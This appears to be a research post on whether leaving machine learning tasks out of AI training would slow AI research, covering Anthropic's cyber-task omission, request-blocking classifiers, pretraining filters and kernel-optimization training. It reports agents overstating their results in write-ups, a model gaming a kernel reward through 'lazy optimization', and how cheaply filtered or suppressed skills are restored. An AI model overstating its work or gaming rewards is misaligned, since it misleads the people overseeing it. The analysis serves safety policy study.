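A model that solves a task in 5 percent of attempts has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raises this success rate, $q$, from 5 to 60 percent makes the model far more useful, but the model could already solve the task if given enough attempts. If $q$ was zero before training, no number of attempts would have been enough, so success after training is a new ability.

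Other work that Mehta and colleagues cite is more favorable to reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning carried over to unseen variants of a task, while imitation led to memorizing. Huan and colleagues found in 2026 that reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred to other fields better than imitation on the same problems. Neither result settles the dispute, because a habit such as checking one's work could raise the odds of success in many fields without making any previously impossible task possible.

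Surge's coding results also fit both views. The many near-misses suggest that the original model was often close to a full solution. The rise from 0 to 5 solved tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 looks more like new ability, but each model had only one attempt per task. If the original model had a 5 percent chance of solving each of those five tasks, it would have had a 77 percent chance of failing all five.

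The office-work study provides weak evidence that training added new abilities. If training only made the model more likely to succeed at tasks it could already sometimes solve, its lead should usually shrink as both models get more attempts. On the held-out office tasks, the trained model led by 17.5 points with one attempt and by 21.3 points in an earlier evaluation with four. But Mehta and colleagues warn that the four-attempt scores do not follow the standard calculation. The training also included imitation of a stronger model, which can itself add new abilities.

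If practice on machine learning tasks only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, excluding that practice mostly raises the cost of getting a success. Suppose a model succeeds at a machine learning task in 60 percent of attempts after training on the full mix of tasks, and in 10 percent under the exclusion rule. To have a 90 percent chance of at least one success, it would need 3 attempts with the full mix and 22 under the rule. If each attempt used 12 hours on one GPU, the limit in *MLExpert*'s tests, the totals would be 36 and 264 GPU-hours. A large company could easily afford the difference on a small task, provided it could tell which attempt had succeeded, but it could not afford 22 attempts at a full-scale training run. If the excluded practice creates new ability, extra attempts would not make up for its absence.

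### Engineering skill without research judgment

Even a model that recovers all of the engineering skill from other training would not necessarily be able to do research. Epoch AI tested research ability by asking agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that they had never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew about the method.

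The agents in the other main test also managed the engineering and failed at the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested frontier agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results and rejected both, though they may have preferred approaches like their own. This test and Epoch AI's cover only three research problems, too few to estimate how often agents would fail.

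The companies that built these agents don't publish their training mixes, so the tests can't show whether machine learning practice had improved the agents' judgment. They do show that an agent can have strong engineering skill without much judgment. A likely reason is that a program can score a classifier's accuracy far more easily than the choice of a research question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the same two papers, similarly notes that benchmarks mostly cover narrow tasks with easily verified results. If the excluded environments mainly teach engineering, they teach the skills that ordinary software training can best replace.

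Engineering skill alone can still speed up research, because people can supply the judgment. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI that assists human researchers. Its later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and describes their AI R&D capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The next generation of models may therefore not show the failures from July and October.

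Developers may also find ways to train judgment directly, for example with the environments described earlier, in which an agent predicts which of two research ideas will do better. Practice at fixing bugs or filling in spreadsheets seems unlikely to teach this judgment, so excluding environments that train it directly could withhold more skill from the agent than excluding another hundred forecasting tasks.

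## Anthropic's omission of cybersecurity tasks from training

The closest precedent for an exclusion rule is Anthropic's decision to leave cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was still far better at cyber work than Opus 4.8. It finds security flaws about as often as Claude Mythos 5, a stronger cyber model that Anthropic released around the same time, but turns them into working attacks less often.

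### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic first mentioned limiting cyber skill through training on April 16, 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7. A week earlier, the company had announced that it would restrict access to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, while it tested new cyber safeguards. In a parenthetical remark about Opus 4.7's weaker cyber skills, Anthropic wrote that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities." "Differentially" presumably means reducing cyber skill more than other skills. The company did not say what method it used, at which stage of training it used it, or what the result was.

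Press reports made Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.7 sound more definite. ITPro wrote that Anthropic had "actively toned down" the model's cyber skills, and The Decoder wrote that the company "deliberately throttles" them. But the experiment may have failed, and it may not have involved omitting tasks from training. A developer can also try to weaken a skill by penalizing its use or by training the model to forget what it knows. Opus 4.7 is therefore poor evidence about omission.

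Anthropic's July statement about Opus 5 is clearer. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks," as it had with Opus 4.8. The model's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report released with it, uses weaker wording. It states that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on such tasks, which leaves open whether the ordinary programming tasks included some security work. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had avoided "offensive" cyber tasks, but Anthropic's own statement has no such limit. Taken literally, it also covers defensive tasks such as patching a known flaw.

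Anthropic disclosed the omission for Opus 4.8 only in July. The cyber section of the model's *System Card* (2026), published in May, doesn't mention it.

Anthropic hasn't specified which stage of training it left the tasks out of. The word "tasks" suggests reinforcement learning environments, and perhaps worked examples for supervised tuning, but this is an inference. The sections on training data in both system cards name only two filtering methods, deduplication and classification. Anthropic could have used classification to remove material about hacking, but it doesn't say that it did, so the models were probably still trained on text about security flaws during pretraining. The training data also included text generated by other models, which could have passed on some cyber skill. Anthropic hasn't published how it defines a cyber task, how many it left out, or what it used in their place.

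### Cyber scores and coding scores

The table compares cyber skill with general coding skill. Anthropic ran the cyber tests with its request-blocking safeguards turned off, so the scores reflect what the models themselves can do.

In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a known weakness in open-source software from a description. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, it has to find a flaw in fully patched software without hints. ExploitBench counts how many of 16 steps a model completes toward taking control of Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Firefox test starts from known crashes in an old version of that browser's engine, and the model has to write a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent. The last two columns measure coding, on SWE-bench Pro and on an internal Anthropic compiler task.

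| Model | CyberGym | OSS-Fuzz, flaw found | ExploitBench, steps of 16 | Firefox, working exploit | SWE-bench Pro | Compiler task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 74% | – | – | 0.8% | – | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 73% | – | 3.7 | 1.2% | 64.3% | 70.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 79% | 38.5% | 5.6 | 8.8% | 69.2% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 79.4% | 10.1 | 52.4% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| Mythos Preview | 83% | 76.7% | 9.9 | 70.8% | – | 77.2% |
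| Mythos 5 | – | 80% | 10.8 | 88.4% | 80% | 85.3% |

Most of these figures come from the two system cards. The cyber scores for Opus 4.6 are from Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the Opus 4.7 card. The compiler scores for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are from a Chinese translation of that card, 花叔's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026). The SWE-bench Pro score listed for Mythos 5 is Claude Fable 5's, which *Behold Mythos!* describes as the same model with added restrictions.

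The April experiment may have slowed the growth of cyber skill, but it's hard to be confident that it did. In its favor, the compiler score rose by almost five points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 while the CyberGym score stayed flat. However, *Section 3*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, gives Opus 4.6 only 67 percent on CyberGym. Anthropic's reported score for an unchanged model thus rose by seven points within about a week, more than enough to hide a real gain in Opus 4.7. The share of Firefox attempts that got partway to an exploit also rose, from 23 percent to 45 percent by the April figures, or to 34 percent by those Anthropic published in May.

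Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 make a better comparison, because Anthropic says it left cyber tasks out of the training of both. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the SWE-bench Pro score rose by 10 points. The share of OSS-Fuzz targets in which the model found a flaw doubled, and the number of working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts rose from 22 to 131. Anthropic attributes the increase to general improvements in capability. This is plausible, since finding a flaw means reading code closely, guessing where it breaks and testing the guess, which ordinary debugging also teaches. But outsiders can't rule out that some cyber practice remained in the training data.

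Opus 5 came out less than four months after Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted. It scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and on finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz, but lower on Firefox exploits.

Opus 5 caught up with Mythos 5 much more in some skills than in others. It closed 93 percent of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Pro and 99 percent of the gap in finding flaws, but only 55 percent on Firefox exploits and 41 percent on CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks. In the Firefox test, the two models differed almost entirely in how often they completed an attempt after making some progress. Mythos 5 made at least partial progress in 225 attempts and completed 221 of them, while Opus 5 made progress in 218 and completed 131.

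### Omission, model size and classifiers

The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would measure the effect of the omission only if Mythos 5 had trained on cyber tasks and the two models were otherwise alike. Anthropic doesn't claim in its announcement of Opus 5 that Mythos 5 trained on such tasks, and the models probably differ in other ways, including size. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the parameter count of Opus 5 among the details Anthropic didn't disclose, but Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which suggests a smaller model. Mowshowitz attributes the earlier lead of Mythos Preview to its size.

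However, size alone doesn't explain the pattern very well. If Opus 5 were weaker at exploits simply because it is smaller, one would expect it to be weaker at AI research too. But in Anthropic's tests of that skill, Opus 5 sped up a kernel by a factor of 449, compared with 431 for Mythos 5. On the harder of two tasks about speeding up language model training, Opus 5 achieved a factor of 14.2, compared with 8.4 for Mythos 5. The omission is a natural explanation for a weakness concentrated in one part of cybersecurity.

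But Opus 5 also did worse than Mythos 5 in areas where Anthropic has not announced omitting any training tasks, including the compiler task and a forecasting task. In another test, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Developing an exploit can also be a long project, so the gap in the Firefox test may partly reflect a general difficulty with finishing long projects.

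The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated attacks against computer networks and found it about as capable as the two Mythos models. Opus 5 completed one of the attacks in 8 of 10 attempts. In a harder one, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. The institute built weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords into these networks. Exploiting them may depend more on knowledge of system administration than on the specialized skill of writing exploits, which would explain why Opus 5 did so well.

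The omission therefore probably accounts for some of the 36-point gap in the Firefox test, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much. Anthropic could find out by training a second copy of Opus 5 with the cybersecurity tasks included, an experiment similar to the one described earlier for measuring the transfer ratio.

The effect of classifiers, separate systems that block requests without changing what the model knows, is easier to isolate than that of the omission because Anthropic can turn them off. In Opus 5, a small detector examines the model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block them. Anthropic tested the older models with and without their classifiers. On CyberGym, the classifiers cut Opus 4.8's score from 79 to 1 percent and Opus 4.7's from 73 to 7 percent. In the Firefox test, both models' scores fell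 to zero.

The classifiers are therefore the main reason ordinary users can't get an exploit out of these models. Omission also weakens stolen copies, and it still applies when Anthropic removes the blocks for an approved security professional. But Anthropic did not rely on omission to make Opus 5 safe to release. It gave the model safeguards similar to those of Fable 5, citing cyber skills that in some cases approached those of Mythos 5. The main difference is that Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which helps programmers secure their own software.

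Classifiers can also distort coding scores. On FrontierBench, a set of difficult command-line tasks, classifiers interrupted 26 percent of Fable 5's attempts and rerouted the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. If they also interrupted some attempts on SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5's score of 80 percent on that benchmark understates Mythos 5's coding skill.

### From cybersecurity to machine learning engineering

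The case shows that a company can leave a domain out of training and still sell a strong general model. Opus 5 scored 70.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 66.1 percent for Fable 5. A rule excluding machine learning engineering tasks wouldn't necessarily make a model uncompetitive at other work.

Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, the part of cyber work closest to ordinary programming, but was worse at writing exploits, which is more specialized. By analogy, excluding machine learning engineering tasks would probably limit an agent's ability to plan experiments more than its ability to debug training pipelines. No test has confirmed this analogy, and machine learning engineering overlaps so much with ordinary programming that the exclusion could limit only a small part of it.

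Exploit tasks are probably easier to identify than machine learning tasks, because their scoring programs check for outcomes that few ordinary software projects reward, such as reading a secret file or taking control of another program. Flaw finding is harder to separate from ordinary software work because it overlaps with code review. Machine learning engineering is more like flaw finding, because its tools appear throughout ordinary data work.

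Partial skill is also more useful in research than in hacking. An exploit that fails at the last step may be useless to an attacker, but an agent that sets up an experiment correctly and chooses poor settings still saves a researcher hours of work. So even if an exclusion rule left a gap as large as the one in the Firefox test, the rule might slow AI research much less than the size of the gap suggests.

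The biggest difference between excluding cybersecurity tasks and excluding machine learning tasks is who would use the skill. Anthropic's main concern about cyber skill is that outsiders will misuse it, and its own research doesn't depend on writing exploits, so leaving those tasks out hindered its researchers little. But its staff used Opus 5 extensively for research and engineering before the release, and leaving out machine learning tasks would slow that work. A developer therefore has a strong reason to interpret a rule excluding machine learning tasks narrowly or abandon it.

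Classifiers also can't back up an exclusion rule for AI research the way they do in cybersecurity. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 already gives degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI, but Mythos 5 doesn't have this restriction. A company that wants to speed up its own research can use the unrestricted model. In cybersecurity, omitting tasks from training supplements a much stronger barrier against outsiders. An exclusion rule meant to limit a developer's own use of AI to speed up AI research would have to work without that barrier.

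## What the base model already knows, and how cheaply later training restores the skill

Excluding machine learning engineering tasks from reinforcement learning limits a model's practice but doesn't remove what it already knows. A base model that has read about machine learning can explain that a suspiciously high validation score often means leaked labels, but it has had little practice at noticing such a score during its own experiment and going back to find the leak.

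A developer could also remove the knowledge by filtering machine learning text out of the pretraining data. The best tests of such filtering come from biology and medicine. They show how much less a model knows when a subject is filtered out of its pretraining data, and how quickly later training supplies the missing knowledge.

### Filtering biology and medicine out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without text related to biological weapons. They used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter of their two filters removed every document with at least two of those terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of pretraining, the milder filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier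 and put back those classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the total computing.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a test in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, and their general abilities did not measurably decline. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology, using 305 million tokens of relevant papers over 10,000 training steps. Two of the four retraining runs updated all the weights, and two trained only small LoRA adapters. Filtering held up far better than safeguards added after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing biology.

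The filter also failed to stop models from doing well on a test of 1,000 questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The study tested only factual knowledge, using multiple-choice questions and models that had not been trained as agents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text more precisely than a document filter can. A document filter discards harmless text and misses medical sentences in the documents it keeps. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical, and only about 23 percent of all documents contained no medical tokens. So they trained a classifier to label single tokens, replaced the medical ones with a placeholder, and left them out of the weight updates. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

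They expressed the result as a slowdown in pretraining. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computing $C_f$ predicts medical text with a certain error, and an unfiltered model needs only $C_u$ to reach the same error. The slowdown is

$$\frac{C_f}{C_u}.$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold for token filtering and about 30-fold for document filtering. The token-filtered model was therefore about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little of its ability in biology, the closest permitted subject. The slowdown grew with model size.

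Teaching the model medicine afterwards takes far less training than the 7,000 might imply. Rathi and Radford measured this separately by training the finished models on medical papers until the models matched an unfiltered one. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Unlearning is easy to undo, so 13 times as many tokens is still not a lot.

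Filters at AI companies may be less effective. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's lead over chance. Coding ability did not decline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a finding that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and suggests that results may depend on the details of the filter.

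### The price of putting knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. They then trained the filtered models on the removed sequences. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, caught up with its unfiltered version after at most about $80 of computing. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the right training text is already available.

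Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. They also tried a stronger method, which periodically interrupts pretraining to make the model worse at medical text. The table shows how much retraining each study used. In every row but the first, this retraining was enough to match an unfiltered model on the study's own measure.

| Filtered model | Retraining | Share of the original training tokens |
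|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, weapons-related biology, 6.9B | 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, document filter, 1.03B | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, token filter, 1.03B | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, filter plus suppression, 1.03B | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins, 3B | up to 1.4 billion | 0.4% |

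The smallest of these amounts would take about two seconds on an H100, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. This figure probably understates how hard it is to regain useful medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up the papers' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues used a harder test, asking questions about facts.

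The studies also report different effects of model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovering the skill took more retraining in larger models, and think this could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a proportion of their pretraining. Both can be true because the amount of pretraining also grows quickly with model size. None of the models studied comes close to frontier size.

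O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand extra training steps cost little, and expect good data to be the scarcer resource. They note that the documents and questions they used, which also cover other kinds of weapons, cost over $200,000 to make. Machine learning has no such shortage, because its papers, code and textbooks are mostly free to download.

### Removing machine learning research

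*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*, a blog post from May 2023, suggests filtering text about AI alignment and machine learning out of pretraining data. Its author was worried about an AI that hides bad goals from its developers, rather than about faster AI research. To hide them, the AI would need to know that it is in training, how training works and how developers test for deception. The crude version of the filter drops the main AI alignment forums and the main online archive of machine learning papers, which the author guesses would cover about 80 percent of the relevant material.

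One objection is that safety researchers want models that can help with alignment. The author proposes checking the filtered model first, then fine-tuning it on the missing research. This plan works only if the knowledge is easy to put back, which is a problem for anyone who wants the model to stay bad at AI research, though not for a developer that just wants to inspect a model before teaching it more.

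The biology results probably wouldn't carry over well to machine learning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small subset of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Some machine learning knowledge is precise, such as the arguments of a PyTorch function or the usual settings for an optimizer. But engineers also depend on habits such as holding back test data, changing one thing at a time and reading the error log before guessing, and these appear throughout statistics, laboratory science and ordinary programming. To filter out these habits, developers would have to remove much of those subjects too.

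Machine learning code is harder to separate out than machine learning papers. Dropping a paper archive leaves the repositories, notebooks, tutorials and forum answers in which people train models. A token filter could blank out the training loop and keep the rest of the file, but the model would then be learning to program from incomplete files. Filtering out medicine made the models a little worse at biology, and the weapons filter that Chen and colleagues tested damaged ordinary chemistry and biology when they set it too aggressively. A machine learning filter could similarly damage programming, the most closely related skill and one that many customers are paying for.

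The developer would also have to get the filter right before an expensive pretraining run. In the medical experiments, starting the filter 40 percent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, and even small increases in labeling errors weakened it considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering errors and high costs among the general difficulties with large datasets.

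Even a filter that removes all the material it targets might not fully remove the ability, because models can infer some of what is missing from related material. Maiwald and colleagues took a model that had never seen viral proteins and tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. In predictions about mutations in viral proteins, this closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model before tuning, and 33 percent on a separate set of viruses. An unfiltered model given the same tuning stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect. The material related to machine learning is closer to it than non-viral proteins are to viral ones, so I would be surprised if models recovered less of the missing ability.

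An agent can also look up what it never learned. The filtered biology models used a passage correctly when the prompt included one, and an agent's sandbox often contains the libraries it needs and their documentation. Reading documentation may be a poor substitute for experience over a long series of experiments, but no one has tested this on a model without machine learning knowledge.

A removable module would let a developer keep machine learning knowledge in a model and control who gets it. *Modular pretraining enables access control* describes a method that stores each sensitive subject in its own part of the network, which the developer can switch off. It worked roughly as well as separate filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which helped develop the method, has not used it in a production model and isn't sure it ever will. With such a module,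 the developer could give customers a model without machine learning knowledge and safety researchers the full one, but its capabilities researchers could switch the module on just as easily.

### Restoring practice

The closest older evidence on models that lack only practice comes from work on hidden capabilities. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023, in a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, that fine-tuning usually adds a thin wrapper around a model's abilities and leaves them intact. A little further training then revives them. Later studies recovered suppressed skills with a few dozen to a few hundred examples.

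Those models had acquired the skill before someone suppressed it, whereas a model under an exclusion rule never fully developed it. How similar the two cases are depends on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, which is unresolved. If it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, restoring the skill should also be quick. No published experiment appears to have withheld practice on machine learning tasks and then restored it, so any estimate of how much training this would take has to come from studies that trained ordinary models on these tasks.

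The cheapest way to restore the skill is probably supervised tuning on another model's work. If each of the 636 recorded attempts imitated in *MLExpert* had run for 12 hours on an H200, collecting them would have taken 7,632 GPU-hours, or about $38,000 at $5 an hour. Training on the recordings costs much less. Even at 100,000 tokens each, they would total 64 million tokens, about a fifth of what the biology retraining used. But a model learns little from too few recordings, as the imitation runs of Zhou and colleagues showed.

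The recordings can come from any capable model that the rule doesn't bind, so if the rule covers only some developers, the others' models can still serve as teachers. Even the developer of the strongest model could use its own models from before the rule. Training on recordings also avoids most of the failed attempts that reinforcement learning involves.

Reinforcement learning costs more because it requires running experiments. At the $4 per H100-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, running the experiments for Zhou and colleagues' training would cost about $2,000, excluding the cost of generating the model's text and updating its weights. Training a small model on a single contest, as Yang and colleagues did, would cost between $800 and $2,300 at the same rate.

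Surge AI's coding study, which used about 13,800 rollouts, gives a sense of scale for a much larger model. Running the code for that many rollouts on tiny Kaggle-style tasks with 20 steps each would cost about $4,300 in machine time, or about $60,000 with full-sized contests. Running the model would add to this, perhaps by more than the cost of running the code.

Restoring skills learned through practice may well cost more than restoring knowledge, at least in small models. Retraining on text cost under $100, while these estimates for practice run from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars. All of these amounts are small compared with the cost of pretraining a frontier model, and a university group could afford the lower ones. A model that writes its own practice tasks could reduce the cost of preparing them.

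Small adapters, like the one Surge trained, make a restored skill easier to share. An adapter saves memory during training but doesn't speed up the experiments. Its main advantage is its small file size, which lets one group do the training and everyone else with the same open model download the result.

These estimates mostly concern skill at Kaggle-style work. Keeping a training run going across thousands of chips takes a different kind of practice, and realistic practice tasks would be expensive. The effect of an exclusion might therefore last longer for this skill than for tuning a classifier. But the companies that most want the skill also have enough chips to teach it.

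### Open and closed weights

Anyone with enough computing power can use these methods on an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the copies. Some people would restore the skill unintentionally. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes an agent to build classifiers from its scans is giving it machine learning practice. The academic projects described earlier already trained Alibaba's open models on such tasks, and nothing suggests that an exclusion by Alibaba would have stopped them. So for open models, the exclusion probably delays the skill only until some interested group pays for the training.

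Outsiders can retrain a closed model only by stealing its weights or using a fine-tuning service, where the developer can inspect what they upload. The developer can also make the model's outputs less useful for training other models. According to the system card that Willison (2026) quotes, the limits on Fable 5's help with frontier AI development cover work such as building pretraining pipelines. These limits could hinder outsiders who want to copy those skills, but the model would presumably still help with a request to predict hospital admissions.

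None of this restrains the developer, which has the weights, the chips and usually a stock of suitable tasks. If it dropped an exclusion rule after following it for two years, it could probably restore much of the ordinary engineering skill within weeks.

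## GPU kernel optimization as a training domain

Base models probably know less about writing GPU kernels than about most other machine learning engineering, so they have more to gain from practice. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) reports that CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its GPUs, makes up less than 0.01 percent of The Stack, a large public collection of code for pretraining. After one large training run at ByteDance, a model's kernels beat an automatic optimizer on 97 percent of benchmark tasks, up from 27 percent. Excluding kernel tasks would probably withhold more skill than excluding Kaggle-style tasks. But a faster kernel shortens a training run by much less than its own speedup suggests. The same skill also makes AI products cheaper, speeds up scientific computing and makes chips from companies other than Nvidia more useful.

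### Memory traffic, tiling and fusion

A GPU does arithmetic much faster than it moves numbers in and out of its main memory. For many operations, a kernel's speed therefore depends mostly on how often it uses that memory.

Suppose a program has to double 100 million numbers, add a constant to each and replace the negative results with zero. At four bytes per number, the array takes up 0.4 gigabytes. Three separate kernels would each read the array and write it back, moving 2.4 gigabytes in total, which takes 0.8 milliseconds on a GPU that moves 3,000 gigabytes per second. An optimization called fusion combines them into a single kernel that carries out all three steps on each number before writing it back. The fused kernel does the same arithmetic but moves only 0.8 gigabytes, so it takes 0.27 milliseconds, a third of the time.

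Tiling helps when an operation needs the same numbers many times. To multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, a kernel needs a full row of one and a full column of the other for each of 16.8 million results. A kernel that fetched them separately for every result would read about 137 billion numbers. A tiled kernel works on blocks of, for example, 128 by 128 results and keeps the numbers it needs for each block in a small, fast memory on the chip, so it reads only about 1.1 billion numbers, 128 times fewer.

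The best block size depends on the chip and the shape of the data. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang et al., 2026) notes that engineers can rarely reuse a finely tuned kernel on another company's chips, or even on the next generation of the same chip. Companies want to automate the tuning because engineers have to keep redoing it.

### Turning speed into a reward

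A kernel task starts from a reference program, usually a few lines of PyTorch, that defines the correct output. The model writes a kernel to produce the same output. The system compiles the kernel, runs it and the reference on the same random inputs, and compares the outputs. If they agree within a small tolerance, the system times both programs. The speedup is the reference's running time divided by the kernel's.

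The reference can run in PyTorch's ordinary "eager" mode, which runs each operation separately, or through torch.compile, which first looks for operations to fuse. The compiled version is harder to beat. KernelBench, the benchmark most of these projects use, has 100 tasks with a single operation (Level 1), 100 with a short sequence of operations (Level 2) and 50 with a whole network (Level 3).

Kernel optimization gives an agent quick feedback compared with other machine learning tasks, because the agent doesn't have to wait for a model to train. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance project, kept only tasks whose reference implementation ran in 1 to 100 milliseconds, though compiling and repeated timing take longer than that.

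Researchers disagree about how much to reward partial success. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project on kernels for AMD's GPUs, gives 0.4 points for code that compiles, another 1.0 for correct output, and a bonus for a speedup of $s$:

$$r_{\text{speed}} = \min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\right).$$

A kernel that doubles the speed earns a reward of 0.375, and one that quadruples it earns the maximum of 1.5. A 10 percent gain, which could be a timing error, earns less than 0.01. Baronio and colleagues also tried rewarding code just for compiling, but their model then wrote kernels that compiled and gave wrong answers. They settled on no reward for an incorrect kernel and 0.3 plus the speedup for a correct one.

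The model learns nothing from such a strict reward when every attempt at a hard task fails. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads, therefore turns these failures into new tasks, in which the model sees the failed code and its error messages and has to repair the code.

### Results of the main training runs

Baronio and colleagues, at Stanford and the AI company Cognition, began by giving the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B a single try at each kernel. The reward stopped rising after 50 training steps. Many kernels were one small fix away from working, but they earned nothing and the model had no chance to fix them. So the researchers let it revise each kernel over four turns, and gave each turn some credit for the kernels that followed. If $S_i$ is the score of the kernel from turn $i$, the reward for turn $t$ is

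$$R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} 0.4^{\,i-t} S_i.$$

Suppose the first kernel fails, the second works at half the reference's speed, and the third is 1.5 times as fast as the reference. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8. The first turn still earns about 0.61 (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.8) because it led to the two later kernels.

The researchers tested the model on 100 new tasks, with 16 attempts of eight turns at each. Training raised the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel from 56 to 82 percent, and the best kernels' mean speedup over eager PyTorch from 0.53 to 1.10. A model trained on single tries also reached 82 percent but had a mean speedup of 0.85, so assigning credit across turns improved speed but not correctness. Taking the best of 16 attempts overstates the model's usual performance. The average attempt's speedup rose from 0.08 to 0.40, with failures counted as zero. Training used 180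 tasks and about 20,000 kernels, which is small enough for a university group.

Other groups work in Triton, a language for GPU kernels that resembles Python and is easier to write than CUDA. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that writes a plan and then the code. They rewarded the plan for speed and the code for correctness, so that code wouldn't be penalized for following a slow plan. The model solved 78 percent of Level 1 tasks within ten tries, compared with 54 percent after imitation alone. The best version with a single reward for all of the text solved 75 percent, so splitting the reward added only three percentage points.

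Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, were more concerned about what they call lazy optimization. A model can write a correct kernel for a trivial step, leave the slow steps to PyTorch, and collect most of the reward. In one of their examples, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014 percent of the GPU's running time, while a better solution to the task covered 86 percent. They added this share to the reward for a correct kernel:

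$$R = 1 + \min(s, 3) + \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}.$$

They also discarded every training sample in which the share was below 30 percent. Finally, they compared each attempt with the average of the others instead of the average of the whole group, because a rare success raises the group's average and cancels part of its own advantage. Their 8-billion-parameter model made 20.0 percent of its Level 2 kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as eager PyTorch, up from 5.6 percent after imitation. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) has since reused the method and the reward.

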